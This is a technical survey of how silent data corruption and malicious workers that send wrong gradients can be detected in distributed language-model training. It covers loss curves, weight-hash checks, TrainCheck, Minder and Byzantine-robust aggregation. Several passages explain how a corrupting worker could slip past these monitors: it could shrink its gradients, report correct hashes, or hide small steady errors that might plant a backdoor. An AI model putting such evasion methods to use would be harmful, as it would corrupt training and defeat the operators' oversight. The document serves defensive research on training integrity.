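The total of 18 incidents is a minimum, because AEGIS runs its checksums on only a sample of calculations, which keeps the slowdown to 0.86%, and doesn't cover every type. ByteDance also replayed whole training tasks and examined unexpected crashes, but found only one more faulty GPU. The sample is also small, so a standard 95% interval for the share of visible incidents runs from about 4% to 41%. That interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 18 incidents as independent even though they occurred on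 only 13 GPUs.

### From an alarm to a cause

Even when a curve shows that something is wrong, engineers may learn little from it about the cause. The ByteDance software bug that first changed the loss by about 0.00001 began with a few wrong values on one GPU, as a hardware fault can. Engineers failed to find it in five days. Each time they reran the job, the symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers. They searched the forward pass of the step where the symptom appeared, but the error had occurred in the backward pass before it.

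Zhou and colleagues report that their tool OpGuard cut the diagnosis to about 15 minutes. It compares intermediate results from two runs bit by bit and reports the first difference. One engineer at the company complained that the loss "gives us no clue where to start".

A real hardware fault took the company's engineers even longer to diagnose, 14 days by hand compared with 30 minutes using OpGuard. One flipped bit had sent a token to the wrong group of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The visible symptom, an error about mismatched array shapes, appeared about 30 operations later and seemed unrelated to routing.

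The same tool, in a mode that runs continuously alongside production jobs, has found 21 machines with silent corruption, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. AEGIS may have caught some of the same machines, since both systems run at ByteDance.

Google's experience is more favourable to ordinary metrics. In the run described in *Gemini 2.5*, suspicious metrics triggered replays that usually identified a failing accelerator within a few minutes, which could take many hours on earlier large runs. The metrics only triggered the replay, during which the system found the faulty chip by comparing checksums from each device.

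### Fifteen faulty machines beside healthy ones

Production records show which errors somebody found, but seldom how the run would have gone without them. To make that comparison, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, took 15 nodes that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption and paired each with a healthy node. Both nodes in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with software that made every calculation reproducible. Healthy nodes always produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

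Error rates varied widely between nodes. On one node, almost 3% of the values that the attention layers produced in the forward pass were wrong. Other nodes made no errors in some tests. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 100.

Much less of this reached the gradient. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues copied the correct weights to the faulty node after every step, so that errors couldn't build up. They measured the length of the gradient error as a percentage of the correct gradient's length. The largest error at any step on any node was 5.1%, and on nine of the 15 nodes the error never exceeded about 1%.

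Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate while training a model from scratch. The loss curves of the faulty nodes were nearly identical to those of the healthy ones, but the weights drifted steadily apart. On one node the weights stayed identical until step 450, when its first error occurred, and then diverged quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar rates even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers conclude that the faults mainly introduce small differences between runs, which ordinary training then widens.

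The distance between weights is a poor measure of damage, because two healthy runs that read their data in a different order also end up with different weights. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using faulty and healthy nodes. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension set, most faulty nodes produced models that answered at most 6.2% of the questions differently from the healthy node's model. Changing the random order of the data on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the answers.

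During fine-tuning on CosmosQA, the loss spiked on several faulty nodes, and most of the runs recovered. On Node 6, however, a spike came near the end, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy node's model. Node 6 produced normal models on two other question sets. An operator watching the loss would have noticed the spike on Node 6, but Node 10 persistently corrupted calculations and gradients without ever visibly changing the loss curve.

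Averaging would make the same faults harder to see in a large run. In these experiments, the entire model ran on the faulty node, so no healthy copies diluted its errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 copies, each worker's gradient was about 22 times as long as the average. At that ratio, if one worker's gradient had a 5.1% error perpendicular to the honest gradient, the norm of the average would rise by less than one part in a million. However, the experiments were short compared with a large run, and Ma and colleagues suggest that longer training or larger models might have produced spikes in pre-training too.

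### Which errors spike and which ones last

Experimenters can't choose where an error occurs on a faulty machine, so three studies from 2026 inserted errors into healthy training runs and compared the results with clean runs.

Tyagi and colleagues ran the largest of these. They simulated defects in an NVIDIA GPU's circuit design, recorded the resulting wrong values, and inserted similar errors on one of 16 GPUs while training small GPT-2 models. Across 7,664 runs they found four outcomes. In some runs the loss spiked and recovered, and in others it spiked repeatedly and got worse. In a third group, no NaN values appeared but the loss settled above its normal level. In the last group, the loss looked the same as in a clean run, but the weights drifted away from the clean run's weights. Models from this group scored somewhat lower on two language tests.

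Most runs finished with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) within 1% of the clean result. For the smaller model in the 16-bit format BF16, 27% of runs crashed and 6% finished with a perplexity that differed by more than 1%. In an 8-bit format, 42% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a difference that large. Crashes were the more common form of damage here, while ByteDance recorded mostly silent incidents. This may be because the simulated defects were often far more active. In some runs they corrupted every step, and nobody removed the GPU. Defects active in 1% of steps or fewer had no clear effect on perplexity.

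The location of the error mattered a great deal. Errors in the weight gradients, which are the numbers a worker contributes to the all-reduce, had little effect. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer's running averages and the division by the number of GPUs. Errors at comparable rates in activations, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another, led to crashes in about 60% of runs. Averaging can't fully explain this contrast, because in pure data parallelism a wrong activation also reaches the other GPUs only through the averaged gradient. It probably does more damage because it feeds into later calculations and corrupts the gradients of many parameters at once.

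Altenbernd and Wiesner flipped individual bits of 16-bit floating-point numbers inside matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent bits, which can multiply a number by an enormous factor, measurably changed the final loss. In the backward pass, some of these flips raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to between 100 and $10^{19}$. Flips in the forward pass never caused such jumps, and their effect on the loss mostly faded immediately. In the experiment that compared individual calculations, every run ended with different weights from the clean run, even when the final loss was normal.

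A few errors pushed the gradient norm to infinity. When this happens, clipping multiplies the gradient by $c/\infty = 0$, so the optimizer gets no new information and continues using only its running averages. In a distributed run, one worker could thus cancel a step's work by thousands of others. The event would be obvious in a log of the norm before clipping, but a log of the clipped norm would show only a zero, which looks harmless.

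Errors in attention are the hardest to judge from the loss. Attention compares a *query* vector from the current token with *key* vectors from the others to decide which earlier tokens matter. In *TrainSDC*, errors in queries and keys moved the loss only modestly when they occurred but left some of the largest differences at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger spikes that later training largely repaired, so the height of a spike was a poor guide to the lasting damage.

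| Where the error entered | Immediate effect | Lasting effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys in attention | Small change in loss | Among the largest differences in final loss | *TrainSDC* |
| Most other parts of the forward pass | Large loss spike | Mostly faded | *TrainSDC* |
| Matrix multiplications, forward pass | Small loss spike or none; normal gradient norm | Weights differed; final loss mostly normal | Altenbernd and Wiesner |
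| Matrix multiplications, backward pass | Extreme gradient norm for some exponent bits | Higher final loss in the worst cases | Altenbernd and Wiesner |
| Weight gradients on one of 16 GPUs | Little | Little change in perplexity | Tyagi and colleagues |
| Activations or passed-back gradients on one of 16 GPUs | Frequent crashes at high error rates | Changed perplexity in some surviving runs | Tyagi and colleagues |

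The models in these studies had between 60 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the errors occurred far more often than they would in real hardware. The studies are therefore better evidence on which kinds of error stay hidden than on how often they do so in a large run.

### How well the detectors work

Two of the studies also tested ways of detecting the errors. Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector follows the size of the weight changes that AdamW makes, because a corrupted gradient matters only through these changes. For each group of parameters it calculates the root-mean-square update,

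$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}U_p^2},$$

where $U_p$ is the change in parameter $p$ and $n$ the number of parameters in the group. It tracks the largest of these values, and an unusually large jump between two steps triggers a repeat of the latest step. The threshold falls when the gradient norm also jumps.

The experimenters injected errors about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The errors raised the final loss of a 60-million-parameter model from 3.50 to 3.61, equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 of the run's 10,000 steps. When the run used the detector and repeated the flagged steps, the loss stayed at 3.50, and each step took about 1% longer. The detector raised no false alarms in clean training. However, the test used the kinds of errors with the strongest effects, and the experimenters switched off the injection during each repeat, so the second attempt was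 always correct.

*TrainSDC* compares this detector with simpler monitors on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Errors occurred at almost every step, each corrupting either ten values (sparse) or 100,000 (dense). The table shows the increase in final training loss over a clean run.

| Protection in the *TrainSDC* test | Ten wrong values | 100,000 wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training diverged |
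| Loss-spike monitor | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| NaN and infinity monitor | 0.0172 | 0.118 |
| Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| Full *TrainSDC* method | About 0 | 0.0006 |

The loss-spike and NaN monitors made no measurable difference to the final loss when errors were sparse. When errors were dense, they kept training from diverging, but the model still ended up much worse. Altenbernd and Wiesner's detector did better in both cases, yet it left twice as much damage from ten wrong values as from 100,000, probably because the dense errors caused jumps large enough to trigger a repeat, while many sparse errors went undetected and their effects added up.

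The full *TrainSDC* method almost eliminated the damage, though mostly not through detection. Its forward-pass checks caught every direct error in the queries and keys, because the method calculates these twice. In the Llama model, the checks caught only 43% of all sparse forward-pass errors and 86% of dense ones. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps across two models.

Most of the benefit against sparse errors came from scaling the gradients. Gradients are typically tiny, so many of their exponent bits are zeros, and flipping a zero to a one makes the number larger. *TrainSDC* multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. The scaled gradients have more ones in the exponent bits that matter, so a random flip is more likely to shrink a value than to inflate it. Even without detection, scaling cut the damage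 caused by sparse errors from 0.0172 to 0.0003. It would not help against a corrupting worker, which can write any value into its gradient.

### What hardware faults imply about attackers

The hardware faults that showed up in the curves typically produced NaN values, crashes or gradient norms far outside the normal range, because nothing limits the size of a defective chip's errors. An attacker could avoid most of these signs by checking a corrupted gradient before sending it and shrinking it if it would stand out. The curves would therefore probably reveal a smaller share of careful attacks than of hardware faults.

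Hardware faults are also erratic, so repeating a calculation on a faulty chip will often give the correct answer and reveal the earlier error. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and the loss went wrong in only one run. A corrupting worker could return the same wrong answer both times, so repeating its calculation on the same machine is a much weaker check.

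But many faults may not have shown in the loss curves because they did little harm. In Ma and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, most faulty nodes changed the model's answers no more than a different random seed did. In Tyagi and colleagues' runs, errors in the weight gradients, where a corrupting worker would most naturally act, usually had little effect on the finished model. A flat loss curve was largely accurate in these cases, because the model had not become noticeably worse. An attack has to change the model in a particular way, and a change large enough to matter might also be noticeable.

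How reassuring this is depends on how much more effect a chosen error has than a random one of the same size. Random errors partly cancel over many steps, like the noise in the earlier drift example, while errors that always point the same way add up in full. Over 10,000 steps, a steady error can therefore reach the same total with a hundredth of the size per step. The random total also points in a random direction, so almost none of it lies along any particular direction an attacker might care about.

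Real faults are less random than this comparison assumes, since a defective circuit can repeat the same kind of mistake, and real training doesn't simply add up gradients. The comparison still suggests that a deliberate error could do far more than a hardware fault of the same size. The experiments with faulty chips can't show how much more, because their errors weren't aimed at a goal.

The attacker's goal also affects how much the loss can reveal. Someone who succeeds in making the model worse in general will raise the loss at least slightly, because the loss measures how well the model predicts text. The operator may still not recognise the damage without a clean run for comparison. Tyagi and colleagues counted a run as changed when its perplexity differed by more than 1%, or about 0.01 in the loss, and the K2-Horizon flagship's loss usually fluctuated by slightly more than that. A backdoor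 can succeed with little effect on the loss, since it can leave predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. Testing whether a small, steady error can plant one requires experiments with malicious workers, because hardware faults offer almost no evidence either way.

Engineers may also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault. At ByteDance, one GPU triggered six warnings within a month, but the company's offline tests could not reproduce any fault. Engineers who see such a pattern will reasonably suspect a marginal chip, especially on a cluster where a real hardware incident occurs every week or so. Replacing the machine stops the corruption whatever its cause, but if they file the incident as a hardware problem, they have no reason to ask who had access to the machine or whether the same person controls others.

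## Would checks on machines and model copies expose a wrong gradient?

Operators can also compare model copies with each other, and machines with each other. Unlike the loss and the averaged gradient norm, these checks can point to an individual worker. But engineers built them to find broken hardware and software bugs, and a wrong gradient can leave everything they measure unchanged.

### Comparing copies of the weights

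NVIDIA's *core.utils* documents a function in Megatron, the company's training library, that tests whether all copies of the model still hold the same weights. Each worker moves its weights from the GPU to main memory, computes SHA-1 hashes of them and shares the hashes with its counterparts in the other copies. SHA-1 turns any amount of data into 20 bytes, and changing a single bit produces a completely different result. By default, each worker compares its hashes with those of the first copy. A stricter mode compares all the copies.

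If the hashes match, the weights are almost certainly identical. A mismatch means at least one copy differs from the others, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or what caused it. With only two copies, it also doesn't show which one is wrong.

The hashes use almost no network bandwidth, but moving and hashing the weights is slow. A worker with 16 gigabytes of weights would need 16 seconds to hash them at a gigabyte per second, a plausible speed for SHA-1 on one processor core. NVIDIA therefore advises against running the check very often.

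A small example shows why the check misses a wrong gradient. Workers A, B and C each hold a copy of a model with a single weight, currently 5.0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The correct gradients are 1, 2 and 3, which average to 2, so every worker moves its weight to $5.0 - 0.1\times 2 = 4.8$. If C sends 12 instead of 3, the average is 5 and every worker moves its weight to 4.5, so the copies still match.

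| What C does | Gradients from A, B, C | Average | Weights of A, B, C after the step | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves honestly | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.8, 4.8, 4.8 | Match |
| Sends a wrong gradient | 1, 2, 12 | 5 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | Match |
| Changes its own copy after the update | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 4.8, 4.8, 4.2 | C differs |

The second case passes because no worker holds the correct value of 4.8 for comparison. Adding more copies or running the check after every step wouldn't help. Megatron combines gradients across copies the same way, according to NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, so the example applies to real Megatron runs.

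Matching weights also don't show that the workers' gradients were similar before averaging. In *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators and gave the workers different random seeds, which changed the order of their data. Losses and gradient norms varied more between workers than in a run with identical seeds, although averaging kept the weights the same. The experiment had no attacker, so the wider spread had a harmless cause.

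The hash check does catch the third case in the table. A memory error in one copy's weights, a faulty optimizer calculation on one GPU or a network error that gives one worker a different average would all cause a mismatch. A malicious worker has less reason to change only its own copy, because the other workers never read it. The exception is when the job saves a checkpoint from that copy, so it is worth running the check before each save.

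### The BLOOM-176B error

A software bug in 2022 shows how useful comparing weights can be. Developers were training BLOOM-176B, an open language model, on 384 GPUs when parts of the model began to differ between GPUs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Training with Confidence* that the bug went undetected for 10 days and took 12 days to diagnose and resolve. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the bug by luck while investigating another one.

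The run used tensor parallelism to split its large weight matrices across GPUs. Each GPU held a full copy of the LayerNorm layers, which rescale activations and were too small to be worth splitting. A bug in the optimizer clipped the gradients of these layers only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart.

Each GPU kept using its own copy, which is probably why the loss stayed normal. The problem would appear only when someone merged the pieces into one model file, which holds only one version of each layer. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging raised its test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

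Megatron's hash check would probably have missed this error. It compares each worker with its counterparts in other data-parallel copies, and the bug affected every copy in the same way, so corresponding GPUs would have matched. The weights differed between GPUs within a copy, so the developers needed a rule that LayerNorm weights must be equal on all tensor-parallel workers.

Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, that learns such rules from examples. It first records short runs of training programs that work correctly, noting function calls and changes to the model and optimizer. It then proposes rules, such as "these two parameters are always equal", and searches the records for a condition that separates the cases where each rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds no such condition, it discards the rule. For the BLOOM rule, the condition is that the parameters have the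 same name, sit on different tensor-parallel workers and belong to a layer that the job hasn't split.

The search for conditions matters because a useful rule may apply to very few parameters. In the BLOOM example, the proposed equality failed for 38 parameter pairs for every pair where it held. A filter that kept only rules that hold for most pairs would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on just two GPUs.

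The tool supports five types of rule. One type, which includes the BLOOM rule, requires two values to be equal. A second type requires one event to happen during another. For example, the weights must change during the optimizer's step. The other three types concern the order of function calls, the arguments that functions receive, and the properties of their outputs, such as the number format.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that had caused no crash or error message. It caught 18 of them within one training step of the first wrong action, including the BLOOM error. Detectors that looked for spikes, bad trends or other anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught only two. TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, though the slowdown reached 60% on a very small model.

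TrainCheck's false-positive rate stayed below 2% when it learned rules from five or six programs, but a job may check thousands of rules, so there could still be many false alarms. In one case study with rules from a single, quite different program, the tool reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real. The false ones followed obvious patterns and were easy to dismiss.

A corrupting worker that changes only the numbers in its gradient would break none of these rules. The functions still run in the right order, the optimizer still changes the weights and the model copies still agree. A rule can't require gradients to be equal before averaging, since those from honest workers also differ. TrainCheck stores only hashes of tensors, so it can check whether two tensors are equal but not whether one contains unusually large values. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation even for ordinary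 numerical problems.

### Finding the odd machine out

ByteDance uses a system called Minder to find failing machines during training. *Minder*, by Deng, Shi and colleagues, lists 21 metrics that the system collects every second. They cover processor, memory and disk use, network traffic and congestion, and GPU activity, temperature, clock speed and power draw. None of them is a loss, activation or gradient value.

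Minder relies on the fact that large training jobs spread the work evenly, so healthy machines should have similar readings. It examines one metric at a time. A small neural network, trained mostly on healthy periods, removes noise from a short window of readings for each machine. If $z_i$ is the cleaned window for machine $i$, Minder computes

$$D_i = \sum_j \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert,$$

the sum of its distances to all other machines. The machine with the largest $D_i$ becomes a suspect if it stands out from the rest by more than a set threshold. Minder raises an alarm only if the same machine remains the suspect for about four minutes. If no machine does, it moves on to the next metric, starting with those that best revealed past faults. Network congestion comes first, then processor use and several measures of GPU activity.

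Deng and colleagues collected 150 incidents from production jobs, using the first three months of data to train the networks and the rest to test the system. Of Minder's alarms, 90.4% were correct (precision), and it found 88.3% of the faults (recall). Without the four-minute rule, precision fell to 75.7% and recall to 77.7%. Each check takes 3.6 seconds on average, but the full delay is longer because the fault must persist for four minutes and the system runs only at intervals, such as every eight minutes.

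These results don't show how well Minder would detect silent corruption. Minder looks for faults that eventually stop the job, and the test included only incidents where engineers could confirm which machine was responsible. In a typical case, the process on the failing machine stops and its processor use drops while the other machines wait for it, whereas a corrupting worker keeps running like the others.

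A wrong gradient needn't change any of the metrics. It has as many entries as a correct one, in the same number format, so it takes up the same memory and network bandwidth. Changing the values also takes very little computation. Training a standard language model needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a copy that processes eight sequences of 8,192 tokens performs about 400,000 operations per parameter in a step. Adding an error to its gradient takes one more operation per parameter.

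An attack that needs substantial extra computation is easier to notice. If a worker processed a ninth sequence to calculate its error, its workload would rise by about 12%. The other workers would wait for it at every step, and a tool that records which worker joins each network operation last would probably identify it. Storing a second gradient or another copy of the weights would also raise its memory use. But an attack that replaced some of the normal work could leave both timing and memory unchanged.

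Minder might miss the extra work, because it takes readings only once a second and one slow machine quickly slows all the others. Deng and colleagues tested more frequent readings by slowing a data link on two of four machines. They measured every millisecond and saw the healthy network cards send their data in a burst and then wait, while the affected cards sent at a low, steady rate. Few operators measure this often because of the overhead. Short bursts of extra work would also be too brief for Minder's four-minute rule.

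Using more metrics isn't an easy fix either. When Deng and colleagues added GPU temperature, clock speed and other measurements that Minder normally leaves out, recall rose only to 88.7% and precision fell to 86.6%.

### Who computes the statistic

All these checks also rely on numbers that the suspect machine reports about itself. A corrupting worker receives the same average as everyone else, so it can calculate the correct weights and report their hash, even if it uses different weights for its own calculations. A stronger hash function wouldn't solve this, because a correct hash only shows that the worker has the right weights.

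The per-worker statistics that Li and colleagues propose have the same weakness. Their code measures each gradient's length on the worker just before the all-reduce, so a corrupting worker could measure one gradient and send another. TrainCheck's records come from the training program on each worker, which a corrupting worker may also control. Some of Minder's metrics have equivalents that can be measured outside the worker, such as traffic counted by a network switch and electricity use measured by a power meter in the rack. Those readings are harder to fake, but a worker could send a wrong gradient without changing them.

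Measuring the gradient where it arrives would remove this weakness. The simplest design sends every gradient to a central collector, but this needs a lot of bandwidth. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of a 375-billion-parameter model is 750 gigabytes, so with 512 copies of the model, the collector would receive 384 terabytes at every step. It could calculate each gradient's length as the data arrived, but it might have to store all the gradients to compare them in full.

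The copies could share this work among themselves. Each would take responsibility for one slice of the gradient and receive that slice directly from all the others, about 1.5 gigabytes from each. The total traffic would be about the same as when machines pass partial sums around a ring, but each receiver would now see the separate contributions and could calculate the squared length of each slice. If $g_{i,r}$ is the slice that copy $i$ sends to receiver $r$, adding the receivers' results gives the true length of what copy $i$ sent:

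$$\lVert g_i\rVert^2 = \sum_{r}\lVert g_{i,r}\rVert^2.$$

The job would have to collect 512 × 512 of these numbers per step, or about one megabyte. The main drawback is that each copy must handle hundreds of separate exchanges instead of passing data to one neighbour, which can be slow on a large network. A dishonest receiver could still misreport the slices it receives, but not those sent to other receivers.

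A wrong gradient can have a normal length, so even a trustworthy length doesn't show whether the gradient is correct. Distance-based tests compare the workers' gradients in more detail, but they also have to allow for honest workers' gradients differing because their texts differ.

The most direct way to check a gradient is to recompute it on a machine that the suspected worker doesn't control. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does something similar to find software bugs. It runs one training step of the distributed program and one of a trusted single-device version, then compares their intermediate results. To learn how much difference rounding alone can cause, it runs the trusted version again with tiny random changes to the inputs. The tool detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron. In one case, the training loss took 4,000 steps to show a 3%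 difference. However, developers run this test before the real training begins, so a corrupting worker could behave correctly until the test was over.

Repeating calculations during the real run is harder, because different types of GPU round numbers differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* considers an outside auditor who repeats the training to check the result. Its method trains in higher precision than the target, rounds intermediate results and shares some rounding decisions with the auditor. If the machines are the same type and the software is reproducible, results can match exactly, as they did on Ma and colleagues' healthy nodes.

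Repeating a whole run would at least double the computation, but random spot checks would be much cheaper. Suppose a job with 1,000 copies adds one trusted copy, which repeats the work of one randomly chosen copy at each step. This adds about 0.1% to the computation. If a corrupting copy sends wrong gradients on $k$ steps, and every check of such a step would expose it, the chance that it escapes is

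$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^k.$$

This is 37% after 1,000 corrupted steps and 0.7% after 5,000.

The job would have to choose which copy to check only after all the gradients had been sent, since a corrupting worker that knew in advance could send a correct gradient for that step. The auditor would also need a record from the receivers of what the worker sent, such as a hash of each slice. Hashes work only if correct calculations of the same gradient match bit for bit. Otherwise the auditor would need the gradient itself and would have to allow for rounding differences, and an attacker could hide a small error within that allowance. A worker that sent wrong gradients at every step would go unchecked for 1,000 steps on average, and its errors would enter the model throughout that time.

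## Can statistical comparison single out the malicious worker?

Recomputing a gradient gives a fairly definite answer but takes extra computation. Comparing the gradients that workers send and looking for outliers takes less. Researchers have studied this approach for over a decade as *Byzantine-robust learning*, where a Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. Their methods usually assume that a trusted machine sees each gradient before averaging, which common all-reduce methods don't allow.

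### Four ways to compare gradients

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from worker $i$, $\bar g$ the average of all the gradients, and $\mathrm{med}_j$ the median of their $j$-th entries. Many tests use some version of these four measures.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Norm | $\lVert g_i\rVert$ |
| Angle to the average | $\cos\theta_i = \dfrac{g_i\cdot\bar g}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar g\rVert}$ |
| Largest deviation in one entry | $\max_j \lvert g_{ij}-\mathrm{med}_j\rvert$ |
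| Total distance to other workers | $\sum_k \lVert g_i-g_k\rVert$ |

Suppose five workers each send a gradient with two entries. Worker E should send (3, 4) but sends (4, −3).

| Worker | Gradient | Norm | Cosine | Largest deviation | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 0.97 | 0 | 10.5 |
| B | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 11.9 |
| C | (2, 4) | 4.5 | 0.91 | 1 | 11.9 |
| D | (3, 5) | 5.8 | 0.94 | 1 | 12.7 |
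| E | (4, −3) | 5.0 | 0.24 | 7 | 28.4 |

E's norm is ordinary, but E stands out on the other three measures. If E had sent (4, 4) instead, it would not have stood out on any of the four. Its norm would have been smaller than D's, its largest deviation would have matched those of B, C and D, and only A would have been closer to the rest of the group. E would still have raised the average of the first entry from 3.0 to 3.2.

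Some methods limit the bad worker's influence without trying to identify the worker. With plain averaging, one worker can move the result anywhere by sending a large enough vector. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) cites an early proof that no linear way of combining gradients can withstand even one malicious worker. Taking the median of each entry is more robust. In the example, the median is (3, 4) whichever of these gradients E sends.

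### Why honest workers look different

Honest gradients vary much more in a real run than in this example. In the earlier case of 1,000 copies, the average gradient had length 1 and each worker's gradient had length 22, nearly all of it noise from that worker's text. Each honest gradient would be at about 87 degrees to the average, and the distance between any two would be about 32.

The variation is also uneven. In a mixture-of-experts model, a worker's gradient for an expert depends on which of its tokens the router sends to that expert. A worker whose text contains a lot of code may contribute much of one expert's gradient and nothing to another's. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that activations are even harder to compare, because they vary more with the training data than gradients do.

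Tests that reject unusual gradients can therefore harm a run with no attacker in it. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed this in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* with images of handwritten digits. Half the images came from one class, and each further class had half as many images as the one before. Rules based on medians or distances learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, because they treated gradients from the other eight as outliers. The researchers advise caution with such rules in language tasks, where the data are often similarly unbalanced.

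Having many parameters also helps a corrupting worker hide an error. Suppose honest workers' gradient norms vary by 10% because their texts differ. A worker could then add an error of length 10, perpendicular to its gradient, and stay within that range. If the error and the honest noise both spread evenly over a billion parameters, the error changes each entry by less than half the usual variation between workers. Along the error's own direction, it is thousands of times larger than the usual variation, but the operator doesn't know which direction to check. Searching for the direction in which each worker deviates most doesn't help within a single step, because every honest worker deviates by about 22 in its own direction.

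An error confined to one parameter would show in the entry-by-entry comparison but might hardly affect a distance. Konstantinidis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large change to one parameter made a model ineffective but had only a minor effect on the norm.

Some filters work better on high-dimensional data. In *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, Data and Diggavi (2020) adapted one to workers with different data, and it tolerates up to a quarter of the workers being malicious. But Karimireddy and colleagues note that the computation in filters of this kind grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model with 375 billion parameters would need on the order of $10^{23}$ operations per step, over a thousand times as many as the training itself. Data and Diggavi also describe a version that reduces the computation by having workers send only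 a random selection of entries. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) lists very high dimension as a limitation of the standard approach as a whole, and cites proven lower bounds.

### A thousand tests at every step

Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when a job applies it to every worker at every step. Suppose a test wrongly flags an honest worker 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 workers, the expected number of false alarms is

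$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$$

per step, and about 63% of steps have at least one. Over the 450,000 steps of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, this would add up to about 450,000 false alarms.

To get only one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of one in ten million per test. If the measure followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have to rise from 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations, a modest increase. It would have to rise much more if extreme values were more common. Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this kind of noise with a distribution in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. There, the threshold would have to rise from 10 to 215, and a corrupting worker could deviate that much further without being flagged.

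Using several measures, or testing each layer separately, multiplies the number of tests again. An operator can compensate by requiring repeated alarms from the same worker, but this already uses some of that worker's history.

### What a worker's history adds

As in the earlier drift example, a small repeated bias adds up over many steps while honest noise partly cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that methods without memory can't exploit this. Their theorem covers every method that gives the same result if someone shuffles the workers' labels at each step. Such a method has no way to know that the same worker always leans the same way. For some training problems, the expected error after $t$ steps is then at least of the order of

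$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the fraction of malicious workers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Running for longer doesn't remove this error.

The theorem assumes at least $4(1+\log t)$ malicious workers, which is more than 50 for 450,000 steps. It therefore leaves open whether a single malicious worker can defeat a memoryless test. It is also a worst-case result, for problems constructed to be difficult and attackers who know everything the honest workers compute.

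The proposed remedy is *worker momentum*. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients,

$$m_{t,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{t,i} + \beta\,m_{t-1,i},$$

instead of the latest one. Averaging shrinks the honest noise but not a steady bias. A malicious worker can still send whatever it likes, but the honest messages are now much closer together, so there is less variation to hide in. Karimireddy and colleagues combined this with a rule that limits how far each message can lie from the previous step's result. They proved that training then converges, provided the malicious workers are a small enough fraction and remain the same ones throughout.

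With the earlier numbers, a 10% tolerance on each step would let one worker among 1,000 add an error of length 10 every time, shifting the sum of the averaged gradients by about 100 over 10,000 steps. If the operator applied the same 10% tolerance to each worker's average over those steps, the undetected shift would be only about 1. This assumes that noise is independent between steps. If one worker always received text in a particular language, its gradients would differ persistently from the others for a harmless reason, and averaging wouldn't remove the difference.

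*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses workers' past gradients to identify and remove malicious workers. A trusted central machine sums each worker's gradients over a shorter and a longer window. It then picks a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers, and permanently removes any worker whose sum is too far from that one. The permitted distance grows only with the square root of the window length, so a steady bias eventually exceeds it.

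This method works only if fewer than half the workers are malicious and honest gradients stay within a fixed distance of the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues object that real noise has no such limit and that permanently removing workers is risky. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say their results also hold, with minor changes, if large deviations are possible but extremely rare. Gradients from language data may not meet even that weaker condition.

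History is also less useful if the malicious worker changes. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes simulations with three workers in which the malicious role moved from one to another, and training with worker momentum drifted towards poor solutions. An attacker with a single machine can't do this, but an operator could accidentally cause a similar problem, because large jobs regularly replace nodes and restart. The records would therefore have to follow the physical machine rather than its position in the job.

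The main practical drawback is memory use. For a model the size of the K2-Horizon flagship, storing one average gradient for each of 1,000 copies would take 750 terabytes. Even if the copies shared this equally, each would need as much extra memory as the weights take up.

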